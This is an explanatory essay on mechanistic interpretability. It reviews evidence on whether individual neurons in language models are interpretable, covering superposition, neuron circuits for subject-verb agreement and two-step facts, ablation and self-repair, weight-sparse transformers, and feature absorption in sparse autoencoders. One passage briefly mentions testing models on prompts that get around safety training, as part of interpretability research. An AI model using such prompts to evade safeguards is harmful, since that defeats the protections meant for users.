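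The closest thing to a clear case of superposition in a language model may be three Pythia neurons that fire together on "social security" and separately on unrelated text. Another Pythia neuron fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", and it is hard to see what chain of small steps would connect the two phrases. But a probe that adds up the three "social security" neurons doesn't show that any later neuron adds them up, so the evidence for superposition is incomplete here too.

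InceptionV1 was also unusually hard to read. Its last layer had almost no interpretable neurons, which Cammarata attributes to flaws in the architecture that overloaded the later layers. Improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had neurons for many specific kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated things in one neuron. Similarly, in Pythia, a larger model had several more specific neurons in place of a smaller model's neuron for text in capitals.

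Linsefors (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors argues that transformers probably use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their neurons, because the stream needs compression far more and superposition in both places would create too much interference. Linsefors also cites a decomposition of a model's weights into components, in which the MLP blocks had fewer active components than neurons.

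The question was far from settled, even within Anthropic. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, still described neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features in ways that depend on the context.

### From descriptions to predictions

Cammarata's essay presents a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper published that November, reports detailed measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Like Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, with separate groups of neurons called experts.

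Tigges and colleagues first tested how many of a layer's activations matter. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains the procedure. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 3,776 (92.2%) to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that comes next. If it starts at 2.0, a rise of 2.9% takes it to 2.058, so the correct token gets about 6% less probability than before. That is a small change after silencing more than nine in ten activations. But the researchers left untouched the model's shared expert, which it uses for every token. When the shared expert is counted, the share of active neurons kept is about 18%, according to inneratom-ai, who repeated the test on 23 models.

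This experiment is mainly useful for showing which part of a neuron's range to study. Tigges and colleagues conclude that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile of its range or below the 3rd. The experiment doesn't show how many neurons a particular concept needs, because the 320 remaining neurons change with every token and carry everything the model is computing at that token.

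To see what neurons do when they fire this strongly, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used it, then clustered these small circuits into modes. Two passages that seem unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had one mode, or one whose effects far outweighed the rest. For example, one neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

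Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, for the same reason that random text makes a poor contrast for "social security". For a neuron that fires on one senator, a description as broad as "American politics" would do very well on the test but wouldn't distinguish the neuron from others with related meanings.

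When a neuron rarely fires, a judge with 95% accuracy can also be wrong about most of the passages it flags. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 1% of passages, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when it does and when it doesn't. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires strongly and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in six would be right.

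Simulation is harder because it requires estimating how strongly the neuron activates at each token. The researchers ablated a neuron, measured the damage to the model's predictions, then put back activations that a model had estimated from the description alone. In the strong range, these estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was recoverable, the estimates would recover about 0.006.

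The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions capture at least part of what activates a neuron most, but a neuron's strongest examples can be a poor guide to the other text it fires on. The Pythia neuron whose top examples were nearly all German words beginning with "Schönhe" also fired on "prime factors".

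How far these results extend depends partly on the text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to Goodfire's work, points out that interpretability is most valuable when a model behaves unexpectedly. It suggests testing models on text such as gibberish, patterns they must learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around their safety training. A neuron may have a different role in such text than in ordinary text.

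### How weak activations change the count

Many disagreements about whether a neuron represents one concept arise because some people look only at its strongest activations and others include weaker ones. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people associated with him. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period.

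Suppose the Titanic neuron fires on 1,000 tokens in a text sample. The 30 strongest activations concern the ship, the next 200 concern voyages and steam engines, and the other 770 are weak and varied. A rater who sees only the top 30 will report that the neuron responds to one subject. A rater who sees 30 drawn at random will get about one on the ship, six on related subjects and 23 that seem to be noise, and may well give up.

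*Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) notes that the rater in Anthropic's 2023 study saw examples from the whole range of activation. Goodfire's strongest results are about strong activations. The difference between a median score of 0 out of 14 and an estimate of 90% therefore reflects a change in what researchers counted, as well as newer models and better tools.

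The tools can also make a neuron's functions seem more unrelated than they are. One tool that Cammarata used listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, but in many of these cases the neuron fired because "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

Tigges and colleagues reasonably defend ignoring weak activations on the grounds that removing them raises the loss by only 2.9%. But the loss is an average over tokens, so a rare concept could depend heavily on weak activations without affecting it much. For example, the loss would also rise by 2.9% if it doubled on 2.9% of tokens of average difficulty and stayed the same on the rest.

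Three neurons together are enough to detect the phrase "social security", but each fires more strongly on some other sequences than on the phrase. A description based on a neuron's strongest activations could therefore easily omit the phrase, and someone searching a list of such descriptions for "social security" would then find nothing.

### What people recognise in images

Studies in which people judged what units respond to have favoured combinations of neurons over single neurons. In the largest, Colin and colleagues collected 15,720 responses from 560 participants about units in ResNet50, an image classifier. They compared 80 neurons from layers throughout the network, each with a direction derived from the same layer.

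To find the direction, they took the 300 images on which the neuron fired most strongly. They then used a form of dictionary learning to express the layer's activations on those images as sums of ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. The idea is that if a neuron responds to both trams and yellow flowers, a separate direction should pick out each.

Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine that barely activated it, and two new images, and chose which of the two belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right half the time. People chose correctly more often for the learned directions than for the neurons, and the difference was greatest in the deepest layers. Ablating the directions also lowered the network's output scores more than ablating neurons did, so the directions were not clearer just because they picked out things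 the network ignores.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The study used principal components, which are simpler to find than a learned dictionary. The first component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible at right angles to the earlier ones. A few components captured much of the variation. Participants in a user study found the most important components significantly easier to interpret than the most important neurons.

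Weak activations can't explain the ResNet50 result, because the nine positive images came from the 150 with the highest activations. A more likely explanation is that these networks are old. Cammarata found that the deep layers of an early image model were much messier than they needed to be, and Colin and colleagues found that directions had their largest advantage in deep layers. But ResNet50 already has connections that let information skip layers, an important improvement on earlier designs, so it isn't clear that Cammarata's explanation applies to it.

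We can learn little about Qwen or Llama from either study. Most of the evidence for legible neurons in those models comes from AI agents and judge models. We lack a comparison, on a recent language model, in which people, or at least independent judges, rate neurons and learned directions over the same range of activation. In late November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

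### One output, two meanings

All of these studies judge a unit mainly by what makes it fire or by the circuit around it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead judge a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream. A neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector w, so they used the J-lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activations into words, to find which concepts w promotes.

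One neuron in the 28th layer of Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, by adding −w with its negative pole, even though it is plainly polysemantic when judged by its inputs. Much of the earlier work relied on automated descriptions of when a neuron fires, and such a description of this neuron does not mention John.

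Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata measured a share of poles rather than of cases, but both results support the same conclusion. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. That should reduce the work of finding a concept, because a label for an output vector in one layer will usually still be right in another.

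A neuron with a clear output is not necessarily a good detector of a subject. When the John neuron fires, the model is more likely to output "John", but we can't tell from this whether the text is about scripture or computer security. Detecting that a text is about the Bible requires reading other neurons.

### How many neurons hold one fact

The John neuron also bears on the older question of whether a model stores a fact, such as who wrote the fourth Gospel, in one place. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022) found some evidence that BERT, an early language model from Google, does. The researchers scored neurons by their contribution to the correct answer and identified about four per fact. Suppressing these lowered the probability of the answer by roughly 30% on average, which is a large effect for four neurons, though most of the probability remained.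 The count also depended partly on the researchers' cut-off, which they adjusted until the average fell between two and five.

In the same year, Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, a method for editing facts, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They scrambled a model's representation of a subject, then restored its activations one place at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The MLP blocks in the middle layers mattered most. By changing the output weights of one such block, the researchers could make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. One block is a small part of the model, but the edit responds to a pattern across all 6,400 of its neurons. Later experiments showed that edits often work just as well in layers that this test had not picked out, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

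Shone and Dunlap traced facts through individual neurons and then switched neurons off. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, and the model reached the answer through several traceable paths. Facts seem to be distributed over neurons that are each fairly easy to understand.

Suppose that 20 neurons each add 0.5 to the score of "John" when the question is about the fourth Gospel, giving it a total of 10, and that the next-best answer scores 6. Some of these neurons respond to the Gospels, some to apostles, and some to requests for an author. Switching off any one leaves "John" at 9.5, so the answer stays the same, and someone testing neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. The answer changes only when nine are switched off, which lowers the score to 5.5. Each of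 the 20 could still have a short, accurate description.

A fact can be spread across several neurons without superposition. A neuron for the Gospels can help answer thousands of questions, and neurons for women, living people and soccer could together pick out a living female soccer player. A model can therefore hold more facts than it has neurons by combining neurons that each represent one concept.

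The number of neurons per fact depends on the purpose. In this example, one neuron is enough to tell that the model is representing "John", a few more would show that the subject is the Gospels, and nine are needed to make the model answer wrongly. Removing the fact could involve all 20, and other facts also depend on many of these. This could be why removing even 3,000 neurons did not fully erase a concept in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*.

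## Singular or plural: the neurons that choose the verb in Llama 3.1

After "The athlete that the managers like", a language model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. To get this right, the model has to represent whether the subject is singular or plural and use that information to choose the verb. We can therefore count the neurons that determine the verb, whereas with a probe we can count only neurons that predict whether a noun is plural.

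In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this count in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that can reproduce a behaviour when the rest are ablated.

### How to test a circuit

The sentences come from a benchmark in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Each pair differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The secretary near the cars" and "The secretaries near the cars". The pairs follow four templates, ranging from a subject alone ("The parents") to a subject followed by a relative clause. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

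The behaviour was measured by the logit difference, m, which is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. If "have" scores 4.2 higher than "has", the model gives "have" e^4.2, or about 67, times the probability of "has". Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, so m measures the choice between singular and plural but not the rest of what the model does to produce a verb.

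The next step is to find the neurons that affect m. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total. "The secretaries near the cars" takes up six tokens, including a marker at the start, so ablating each neuron at each token would take about 2.75 million runs of the model for this sentence alone. Arora and colleagues instead estimated all the effects at once with attribution scores:

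score = (activation in this sentence − activation in its partner) × slope

The slope is the amount by which m changes per unit of activation. If a neuron's activation is 3.0 in the plural sentence and 0.5 in the singular one, and the slope is 0.2, its score is (3.0 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.5. But the slope varies as the activation changes, so the usual method, integrated gradients, averages it over several points between the two activations, here ten. A newer method, relevance patching (RelP), holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for the current sentence, which makes the slope constant and requires only one backward pass. *RelP* (2025) describes the method in detail.

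Finally, the researchers kept the k neurons with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activations, and ran the original model. Write m(circuit) for the result, m(rest) for the result when they ablated the circuit instead, m(none) for the result with every neuron ablated, and m(all) for the intact model. The two scores are

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

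completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the logit difference is 4.2 in the intact model and falls to 0.2 when every neuron is ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.6/4.0, or 0.9. If the remaining neurons alone give 0.6, its completeness is 0.4/4.0, or 0.1.

Completeness can reveal omissions that faithfulness does not. If a model had two separate sets of neurons that could each choose the verb alone, either set would have a faithfulness of 1. But ablating one would leave the other working, so completeness would also be close to 1, revealing the omission.

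### About 200 neurons

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to bring both scores close to perfect. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token where it belongs to the circuit, so the number of different neurons is smaller. For example, in a larger circuit of 500 for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron that responds to plural subjects appears three times, at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". The 200 are therefore more fairly described as about one in 14,000 of the 2.75 million combinations of neuron and token than as one in 2,300 of the model's neurons.

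The count depends heavily on what one treats as a unit. Earlier circuit studies often used the MLP block's outputs as their "neuron" baseline, after the second set of weights has mixed the neurons together. Circuits made of these outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of the neurons' own activations. This is expected because the block's outputs have the same arbitrary axes as the residual stream.

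Switching to activations removed most of the advantage of SAE latents over neurons, and switching from integrated gradients to RelP removed the rest. Tests on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, gave similar results. Part of the earlier evidence against neurons therefore came from measuring the wrong values instead of activations, and from ranking neurons with integrated gradients, which is noisier than RelP.

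Two hundred neurons is still far more than the handful that can be enough to detect a concept. One reason is that a circuit has to include every stage of the process. At the subject, the important neurons are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether the noun is singular or plural. At the last word before the verb, they are mostly in the final layers and favour one form of the verb. Detecting a plural subject only requires reading the first group.

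The connections between neurons also far outnumber the neurons. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections, they had to keep about 100,000 of them for a faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

A less demanding standard gives a much smaller count. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit for subject-verb agreement in the Pythia model with a billion weights. The circuit has one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) and 18 neurons, ten of which act at the subject and eight at the last word before the verb.

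Setting these units to their averages reduced the logit difference from 3.48 to 0.76, a drop of 78%. Giving them the values they take in the partner sentence moved it to −2.29, 83% of the way to the partner's −3.48. The researchers selected the neurons partly by hand and don't regard the circuit as complete. The two counts come from different models and tests, but it makes sense that explaining about four-fifths of an effect takes far fewer neurons than explaining nearly all of it.

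Yao and colleagues also tracked subject-verb agreement during training. The model learned it within the first 2% of training steps, but the circuit kept changing long afterwards. It generally came to depend on fewer neurons, and a different attention head became the most important. A list of neurons made partway through training could go out of date even though the model's behaviour had barely changed.

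### Dallas, Texas and Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Anthropic researchers had traced these steps in another model using cross-layer transcoders, which are learned dictionaries that replace the MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

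They kept each neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's five most likely next tokens, except for 12 that were active on almost any text, which left 257. Using existing automated descriptions, they picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups: six for "capital", six for "state", two for Dallas, two for Texas, four that push the model to name a capital, and three that push it to say "Austin".

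The researchers then steered each group, multiplying its activations by a chosen factor. Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". In a wider test, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

These results are strong evidence that a few neurons can represent an unstated step and influence the answer, but weaker evidence that the two Texas neurons are the only ones that represent Texas. The researchers selected the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and chose each group's steering factor on this one question.

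The replication is still valuable because it uses the model's own neurons. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a small artificial model, that these dictionaries can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps that gives the same output. A method that replaces part of the model could therefore miss the kind of intermediate step at issue here.

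Finding the right neurons is harder when the descriptions are poor. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for 10,000 addition problems. For each possible last digit of the sum, they found neurons whose contribution to the answer depended on that digit. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 had an AUC of 0.999. Like the description of the "John" neuron, its automated description leaves out this kind of role; it describes the word "and" before lists. In *ADAG* (2026), the same team automates more of this work by grouping the neurons in a circuit and having a language model summarise what drives each group and what the group does.

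### What the count leaves out

The 200 neurons can't perform agreement by themselves, because only attention can move the subject's number to the position where the model chooses the verb. Arora and colleagues left attention running when they tested MLP circuits, but did not count it. In the smaller circuit from Pythia, ablating the one attention head reduced the logit difference by 67%. Yao and colleagues traced nearly all of that effect to a single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output, so including attention may add few directions to read, although someone has to find the right head and direction first.

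The choice of test sentences is another limitation. The Pythia circuit held up fairly well on natural sentences from Wikipedia, where ablating it removed 73% of the logit difference, and on sentences with relative clauses. It failed when the researchers added an adverb to the template. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites similar problems on another task, where different wordings produced systematically different circuits. Units that recognise particular words are especially hard to count from a few templates. *RelP* excluded the first third of each circuit from its evaluation because early units often respond to specific words that may not recur in the test sentences.

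Ablation can also understate how much a unit matters. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads in several models, though the compensation was partial and noisy. These models seem to contain backup units that become active when others are ablated.

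*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts a quarter of what the first adds. Together they add 3. Ablating the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4. The second neuron's contribution rises from −1 to 0, which looks like compensation for the loss, although the neuron still follows the same rule.

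To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, judge whether statements were true. They gradually weakened the signal in the most important neurons and measured the response of 81 later units. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the amount of signal removed, whereas backups that switched on would be expected to change suddenly at some point. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights like the second neuron in the example. In Llama 3 8B, a single neuron accounted for 53% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

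Some neurons lower the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms. A circuit that omits them can have a faithfulness above 1, because its logit difference is larger than the intact model's. The smallest set of neurons that reproduces a behaviour may therefore leave out neurons that normally suppress it.

A model may contain several circuits that can each do the same task, which is a more serious problem for any single count. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Ann". They searched for a small set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the roughly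 32,500 connections. Both were 100% accurate, and they shared only 96 connections.

A completeness test would not have revealed the second circuit. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many overlapping mechanisms for the same task. A search with so many connections to choose from might also assemble a working circuit that the intact model doesn't rely on. Either way, a small and accurate circuit may not be the only one.

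### Training a model to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model to have small circuits instead of searching for them in an ordinary model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model, gradually reducing the number kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

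The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model must close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 units and nine connections. The units include individual numbers that the model reads from or writes to the residual stream. One neuron fires on an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

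Researchers can understand a circuit this small well enough to predict mistakes. In another task, a model has to decide whether to close one list or two nested ones. Gao and colleagues found that the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Both the full model and ordinary models of similar ability made this mistake. This comes close to the strongest claim on Shi and colleagues' scale, which is that an account predicts the results of new interventions.

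Sparse weights may also make individual connections easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in a small Pythia model.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current chips are designed for mostly nonzero weights. For a model of a given size, sparser weights also make predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a difficulty a year later. Llama 3.1 8B, by comparison, has about 8 billion weights. Even in the small models, a researcher needed about a day to work out each of the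 three circuits that the team examined closely.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer model, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. This method could avoid replacing a capable model with a sparse one, but the evidence so far comes from very small models and two simple tasks.

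*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates Gao and colleagues' main results but presents evidence that the small circuits don't match what the sparse models actually compute. Gao and colleagues also point out that setting the units outside a circuit to their averages is a fairly lenient test. A stricter test gives each of those units a value it took on some other text, which should make no difference if the unit is irrelevant. In early experiments, this test was much harder for their circuits to pass. The count of 200 neurons in Llama also comes from a test that uses averages, so it would probably be higher under the stricter one.

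## The first letter of a word: sparse dictionaries on Gemma 2

Unlike sparse training, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the model unchanged. Many researchers hoped that each latent in an SAE's dictionary would match one concept, so that anyone could read the concept from a single number. Words that begin with S are a good test of this hope because nobody can dispute the labels.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) ran the test on Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token. They used SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection for the Gemma 2 models.

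### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the stream into latents, and a decoder, which turns the latents back into an approximation of the stream. Write x for the stream at one token. Each latent has its own list of encoder weights e, a constant b, and a list of decoder weights d. In the simplest design,

latent i = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = latent 1 × d₁ + latent 2 × d₂ + … + c

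The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and c is a fixed list. Computing a latent therefore means reading a direction and setting negative results to zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the latents)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises active latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the SAE could copy the stream, using one latent for the positive values of each number and another for the negative. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the latents would be no easier to understand than the stream.

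Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents for each token. A JumpReLU SAE, the kind in Gemma Scope, sets each latent to zero unless it exceeds its own learned threshold. L0 is the average number of active latents per token, and it ranges from dozens to a few hundred in the experiments below.

Researchers hope an SAE will learn one latent per concept because they assume the stream at each token is a sum of a few concept directions. With one latent for each of the French, Python and patent directions, an SAE can describe a French token using a single active latent, whereas most other sets of three directions would need two. The concept directions give the sparsest description, so training should find them. This argument fails when one concept is always present with another, as "begins with S" is whenever the word is "short".

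### A latent for S that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the stream at the new word. For each letter, they trained an ordinary probe on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. The probe could use every number in the stream. They then looked for the latents whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe, and usually one or two stood out.

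In an SAE for layer 3 with an L0 of 59 (the average number of latents active per token), latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that begin with S. Its F1 score of 0.81 is good for one latent, but the best latents did not match the ordinary probes in any of the SAEs. At low L0, the letter detectors were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while at high L0 they missed fewer words but raised more false alarms.

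Latent 6510 fires on a series of words that begin with S but not on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fires instead. Its decoder weights point slightly in the S direction, with a cosine to the probe of 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

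To test whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers ablated each latent and measured the model's score for the right letter minus its average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they first removed the S direction from latent 1085, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. So for this word, the information that it begins with S passes through a latent that anyone would label "short". Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption".

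### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let s be the direction for "begins with S" and t the direction for the word "short", each of length one and at right angles to the other. The stream at "short" is then s + t, and at "sun" it is just s, ignoring everything else about the words. There are two ways to reconstruct both words perfectly:

| | Latent 1 reads | Latent 1 adds | Latent 2 reads | Latent 2 adds | Active on "short" |
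|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | s | s | t | t | both |
| Absorbed | s − t | s | t | s + t | latent 2 only |

In the absorbed version, latent 1's activation on "short" is 1 − 1 = 0, and latent 2 supplies both directions. The SAE reconstructs the input equally well with one active latent instead of two.

Suppose the general concept is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The average sum of the latents is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 for the separate version and 0.25 for the absorbed one. In the many SAEs that fix the length of each latent's decoder weights at one, latent 2 must reach 1.41 to supply s + t. This raises the absorbed version's average to 0.27, still below 0.30.

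Chanin and colleagues used these frequencies in a toy experiment with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean latent for each. When one concept occurred only with another, absorption appeared, as expected from the arithmetic. A weaker form appeared when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Absorption also occurred in a variant of the TopK design, which has no penalty on the sum of the latents, because using fewer latents for one pair of concepts leaves more latents for everything else.

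Better training alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, because absorption helps an SAE do better on its training objective. Chanin and colleagues count a word as absorbed if the probe classifies its first letter correctly, none of the main latents for that letter fire, and one other latent that points partly in the probe's direction has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. If the probe correctly identifies 500 words beginning with S and 40 of them are absorbed, the rate is 8%.

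Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher for wider and sparser SAEs and varied greatly from letter to letter. The measured rate is probably too low, because it leaves out words for which several latents share the S direction or the main latent fires weakly. Absorption can't be measured in Gemma 2 2B after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the letter to the position where the model answers.

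### Absorption and feature splitting

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which a general latent in a small SAE becomes several more specific ones in a larger SAE. In one Gemma Scope SAE, latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that begin with a capital "L". One can read both to find all words beginning with L. Letting a probe use two latents instead of one raised its F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. Much the same happened to the Pythia neuron for text in capitals.

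In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask sort the latents of a larger SAE into those that carry information the smaller SAE lacked and those that more sparsely represent information it already had. A larger dictionary can therefore have more latents for a concept without providing any more information about it.

Splitting adds a little to what must be read. Absorption mostly makes the reading harder to check, because the main latent's strongest examples all begin with S, and nothing about them suggests that "short" is missing. The missing words are also scattered among latents that people would label with particular words. Chanin and colleagues cite earlier work that decomposed the latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". To find every latent that carries the first letter, one would have to examine such latents individually or compare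 the SAE with a probe trained on labelled words. Chanin and colleagues used a probe, so their check required labels, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

### The effective number of latents

When a concept is spread over many latents to different degrees, counting every latent that ever fires overstates the spread. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, use a measure that gives less weight to latents that contribute little. They take each latent's average activation on examples of the concept and divide it by the total over all latents, which gives shares p that add up to 1. The effective number of latents is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

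effective number = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

If three latents have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.04, and the effective number is e^1.04, or about 2.8. The effective number would be 3 if the three shares were equal, and 1 if one latent had the entire share.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people and asked it about six relations, such as birth city and employer. In an ordinary SAE, the effective number of latents per relation ranged from hundreds to thousands, depending on the layer.

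The measure includes every latent that fires on questions about a birth city, even those that fire equally on all other questions, so a high value doesn't mean that someone must read hundreds of latents to tell which relation a question is about. Suppose one latent fires only for birth cities, and 300 others fire just as strongly on every question. The effective number is 301, but the first latent alone detects the relation perfectly. The measure shows how much else is active alongside a concept, which matters for interpreting a set of active latents, but it is a poor guide to how few latents could detect the concept.

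Counts based on changing the model's answers can also be very large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a test in which copying some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing, for example, the language it gives for Paris. They searched for the smallest set of latents sufficient across many cities. Out of about 65,000, the search selected 2,828 in a TopK SAE and 12,900 in a ReLU SAE. A large share of these latents may be specific to particular cities and countries, so any one city could need far fewer. Still, anyone who wanted a complete list of latents for "the country a city is in" would have thousands to check.

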